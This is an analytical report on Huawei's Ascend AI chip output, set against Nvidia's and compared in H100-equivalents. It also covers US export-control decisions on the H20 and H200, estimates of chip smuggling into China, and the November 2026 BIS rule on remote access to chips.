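Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, half of Epoch AI's total. So the forecasters were right about the HBM shortage but wrong about how tightly it would cap the number of chips. Epoch AI's median, however, depends on Huawei carrying out its plan.

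The leftover foreign memory accounts for another 430,000 chips, all 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and used about 7.6 million of them in late 2024 and 2025, including those lost in failed packages. The remaining 2.8 million would support 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because smuggled HBM left more of the stockpile unused in 2025. Beyond the 430,000, it adds 80,000 950DTs built with memory smuggled in 2026. The two additions based on smuggling are the least certain part of the total. Epoch AI estimates them by converting unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors into memory at an assumed price, and calls the result "highly speculative".

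| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | Ascend production capacity | 200,000 or fewer | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Ascends shipped (2025), 910Cs that domestic HBM allows (2026) | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025 | Huawei AI chips, median and high scenarios | 400,000 and 800,000 | 1 million and 2 million |
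| US officials, reported December 2025 | 910Cs Huawei could produce | – | "a few million" |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascends of all types | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Kessler did not update his figure when he returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026. In his prepared statement (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), he asked for money to raise the number of enforcement posts from 299 to 669 and gave no estimate of Huawei's output.

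### From chips to computing power

Ascend chips differ in power, so Epoch AI compares totals by converting each chip into H100-equivalents, dividing its peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. It uses 8-bit arithmetic for most chips and 16-bit for the 910C, which does not support the 8-bit format. A 950 counts as about 0.5 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8. The 2026 estimate therefore converts to about 540,000 H100-equivalents from 1.07 million 950s and about 340,000 from 430,000 910Cs, for a total of 880,000.

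Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Huawei would need stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory to reach even that level. If it had only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would be nearly two-hundredfold. All the computing power figures are based on theoretical peak speeds.

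The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 800,000 910Cs would have given Huawei about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, so 200,000 would have given it a little over 1 per cent. If Kessler's figure was wrong, the error barely affects a comparison with Nvidia, but it matters much more to an estimate of how many Chinese customers Huawei can supply.

In *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (April 2026), Moolenaar said that Huawei's planned 750,000 950PRs amounted to "less than one week of quality-adjusted U.S. AI chip production". He must have meant American-designed chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. By the same conversion, the 950PRs equal about 380,000 H100s. Nvidia's output of 23 million H100 equivalents a year is about 440,000 a week, so it would match Huawei's 950PRs in six days. Adding other American designers would shorten the time.

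Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that leads to a similar result. It puts American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, or about 132,000 a week. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. At those ratios, 750,000 950PRs equal 94,000 to 150,000 B300s, or five to eight days of American output. Moolenaar's "less than one week" is therefore about right, although it could be off by a day.

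## Dependence: the case for selling chips and the H20 and H200 decisions

Huawei cannot make all the AI chips that Chinese developers want, so Washington can either leave the shortage in place or sell into it. In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to sell. Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*), meaning the chips, software and tools on which they build AI. He said America would stay one step ahead of what China could build, "so they keep buying our chips". China would not get America's three best chips; Lutnick thought "fourth best is where we've come out". Sacks told CNBC the same day that Nvidia's H20 was a "deprecated chip" and that it was important to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

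Their argument needs four premises:

- China can build its own AI chips, so a ban hands the market to Huawei.
- American chips sold in China take the place of Huawei's.
- Developers stay with the tools they know.
- Their dependence is worth more to the United States than the computing power it sells.

"Addicted" can mean that a Chinese company relies on Nvidia commercially, because switching to Huawei would take time and money, or that Washington has leverage over the company. Washington has leverage only if it can get something by threatening to cut the company off, so the threat has to be credible and has to take effect before a substitute arrives. Nvidia profits from the reliance whether or not Washington gains leverage. Sold chips are also a weak source of leverage, because a buyer keeps the ones it has and a cut-off only prevents it from adding more, whereas the owner of a rented chip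 can switch it off.

Lutnick's "one step ahead" claim was only partly true of the H20. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the chip delivers 0.148 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, less than a fifth of the Ascend 910C's 0.78. The H20 had an edge in inference because its memory bandwidth was higher, at 4 terabytes per second compared with the 910C's 3.2.

### From the H20 letter to the H200 rule

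The same administration had stopped H20 sales three months earlier. On 9 April 2025 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export the chip. Rhodium Group points out that it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent the same day. The following week, Nvidia told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use, and it later booked $4.5 billion. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the White House had assured it that licences would be granted.

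Officials gave reasons for the reversal that are hard to reconcile. Besides the dependence argument, Lutnick suggested that allowing H20 sales was a concession to Beijing in return for rare earth magnets, which China had been withholding. But as Rhodium Group notes, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate after trade talks in London that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Officials also claimed for the first time that they had always meant the April ban as a bargaining chip. If so, Washington's leverage came from withholding chips, whereas Lutnick had argued that it would come from selling them.

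In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State" and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government from charging a fee for considering an export licence. The constitutional objection might not apply to chips shipped straight to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, because they never leave an American state, but the objection under the Act would remain.

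The government can have received little money from the 15 per cent arrangement. At the end of August 2025 Nvidia reported that it had sold nothing under the new licences and that the government had published no regulation on the arrangement. It later reported about $50 million in revenue from all H20 sales for the quarter ending in October, 15 per cent of which is about $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. White House officials had cited Huawei's CloudMatrix system in support. The decision was a bigger step than the H20 reversal because the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 in 8-bit arithmetic. By the same measure, it is about twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory.

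BIS wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026. A BIS spokesperson quoted in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) said applicants who meet additional security requirements qualify for "case-by-case consideration rather than a presumption of denial". The requirements include limiting a chip's sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers and having an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Trump then imposed a 25 per cent tariff on these chips as they enter the United States on their way to China. Because the tariff is an import duty, it avoids the ban on export taxes, at least in form.

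### Whether American chips would displace Huawei's

The evidence on Huawei's output weakens the claim that an Nvidia chip takes the place of an Ascend. A company as short of memory as Huawei can usually sell whatever it builds, so an H200 adds to China's computing power and takes few sales from Huawei. In July 2025, Rhodium Group reported a similar objection from critics, who said the administration overestimated Huawei's ability to meet Chinese demand. It added that the H20 would relieve a shortage of computing power for inference, which China needs to spread AI through its factories and logistics.

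Supporters of sales can reply that they are concerned with competition in later years. With the Chinese market to itself, Huawei would earn money to develop its next chips, and thousands of developers would find and fix the faults in its software. An official who believed that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 had reason to expect this soon. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast of Huawei's output that Epoch AI's estimate does not support for 2026.

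The premise about tools has better support. Nvidia's software, CUDA, is much easier to deploy and maintain than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and Rhodium Group expected Chinese developers to prefer Nvidia for the time being. But Huawei was reportedly working on software to run CUDA-based models on Ascend chips. It had taken the same approach with phones. Its HarmonyOS operating system ran Android apps until 2024, when Huawei released a version that no longer depended on Android. Chinese companies had also dealt with three years of changing American rules. A buyer that lost access to the H20 in April and regained it in July has good reason to buy the chips and keep investing in an alternative.

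Moolenaar proposed a middle course in 2025, under which the United States would sell China only chips slightly better than those China can make itself. Chinese companies would still have a reason to buy American chips, and each chip sold would add less computing power than an H200 does. The H200 is twice as fast as the Ascend 950, so it would probably not qualify. Like any limit tied to the performance of Huawei's chips, his proposal would also reward Beijing for improving China's chips by allowing it to buy better American ones.

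### Beijing's refusal

The dependence argument is about Chinese developers, but Beijing also influenced which chips they bought. Rhodium Group warned in July 2025 that the policy assumed Beijing would not intervene, and noted that energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already barred H20 installations on paper. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. The Financial Times reported that senior officials had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, probably made the dependence strategy harder to carry out by explaining it on television.

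China resisted the H200 too. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks cited news reports in saying "They're rejecting our chips", and signalled doubt that the approach would work, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Lutnick told senators in 2026 that Beijing had not let its companies buy the chip. On 14 July, Kessler testified that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

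In August Beijing relented a little and admitted the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences granted case by case (James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had to keep most of the chips that the US allowed it to buy outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its latest quarter (Betz (2026), *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), about 2 per cent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the company would no longer ship these products to China and had left them out of its forecast (Caixin (2026), *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*).

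This history does not refute the claim that Chinese developers would become dependent on American chips if they could buy them freely, because they never could. It may even support it, since a government has little reason to keep out chips that its companies would soon abandon. Beijing asked for looser HBM controls but turned away finished American chips, which fits this reading.

Selling chips to keep China dependent has worked badly as a policy, though, because it needed Beijing's consent, which Beijing withheld for most of the period from August 2025 to August 2026. Supporters can say that the United States never tried sales at scale, but they must then explain why Beijing would allow such sales later. Chinese companies also kept seeking Nvidia chips through rental and smuggling while the controls were in force, which suggests that licensed sales were not necessary to keep them reliant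 on Nvidia's tools.

### What sales and smuggling add to China's computing power

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records on 19 November 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties by 11 May, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, ABC News reports. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

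Since an H200 is as fast as an H100, these approvals come to roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate for all the Ascends Huawei will make in 2026. Full delivery would have given Chinese buyers about twice as much computing power as Huawei's chips alone. Three million H200s, the number the Council on Foreign Relations considered, would provide more than three times Huawei's estimated output for the year. The approvals are the most BIS had allowed to be sold by May, and at the illustrative price above, the latest quarter's sales were less than a tenth of that.

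Former officials of both parties opposed the H200 decision. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told House members in January 2026 that the sales would speed up China's military modernisation. Finer, testifying the same month, defended the earlier aim of widening the American lead. The Pentagon's list gives some support to Pottinger's claim, but it does not show how a listed company would use a given chip. The list also includes the carmaker BYD, for which BIS approved 4,000 chips.

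Smuggling may have brought more into China than the licences did. In *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If all of them were Blackwells in NVL72 racks, which use about 2 kilowatts per chip, there would be about 745,000 chips, with about twice the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Older chips would deliver less computing power for the same electricity. The estimate also covers chips accumulated over time, while the Huawei figure covers a single year's production.

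Nanos and colleagues' public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Part of the mismatch arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The category also includes general-purpose servers that need no licence. They infer that many of the servers are AI servers because those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average price between $350,000 and $450,000. They estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

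The price is good evidence that AI servers are among the goods, but the $11 billion total supports only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips at eight per server. Those chips would draw well under half a gigawatt. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on private data, including data on re-exports from the United States, which the analysts believe are the largest source.

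Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from December 2026, combines these channels. It compares the total AI computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Trump strikes deals with Beijing and steers Chinese customers towards renting from large American cloud companies. In the other, Washington enforces controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The resulting ratios for 2030 depend heavily on how fast China's own chip production grows.

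| American computing power relative to China's in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Deals and supervised rental | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement more than triples the gap if Chinese production grows slowly, but increases it by only two-thirds if production grows fast. The case for selling is therefore strongest if production does grow fast, as its supporters assume, because denial then achieves least. If Huawei stays short of memory, selling and renting chips to China narrows the gap much more. In the nearer term, Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the gap in 2027, from 6 to 12 times. Its scenarios change several policies at once, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the H200.

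Nobody can directly compare these ratios with the value of dependence, which lies in the concessions Washington could win from Beijing by threatening to cut off chip sales. This kind of pressure has worked on Washington at least once. In 2025 Beijing restricted magnets that American factories needed, and by Lutnick's account Washington gave up the H20 ban to get them back.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

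Export controls apply when someone ships a chip, and for years Chinese companies could legally rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore instead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by August 2026 BIS was mapping how they did this, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite sources who said that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's China business three times and that Lutnick had stalled them.

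BIS released the rule on 15 November, and its announcement described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The rule took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out its main terms:

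- An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, counted across data centres that are linked to work as one.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
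- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now require licences, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It is about 220 of the newer B300s, or about three racks of 72, based on Epoch AI's figure of 13.5 petaflops per chip in 4-bit arithmetic. That is enough for a small company but not for a laboratory training a leading model.

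Renting out chips gives Washington more leverage than selling them, provided that the data centre's owner obeys American orders, because the owner can end the service at once. The BIS rule keeps that option open by requiring a licence for renting instead of banning it. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, reports that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. The outcome may therefore depend on Lutnick, who had delayed the curbs, according to Caputo and Curi.

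Officials soon differed over whether to tighten controls. On 20 November Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to ABC News. Three days later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told CNN that controls would be "tightened up" if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He said procedures for selling the next generation would also become more rigorous (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if Bessent meant only licensed sales of older chips. But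 Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) expected that, under tighter controls, demand for cheap AI services would speed the move to domestic chips. Lutnick and Sacks had said that selling chips to China would prevent this outcome.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, restated the broader case for chip sales before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He argued that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". By the next day, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast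 Asian countries.
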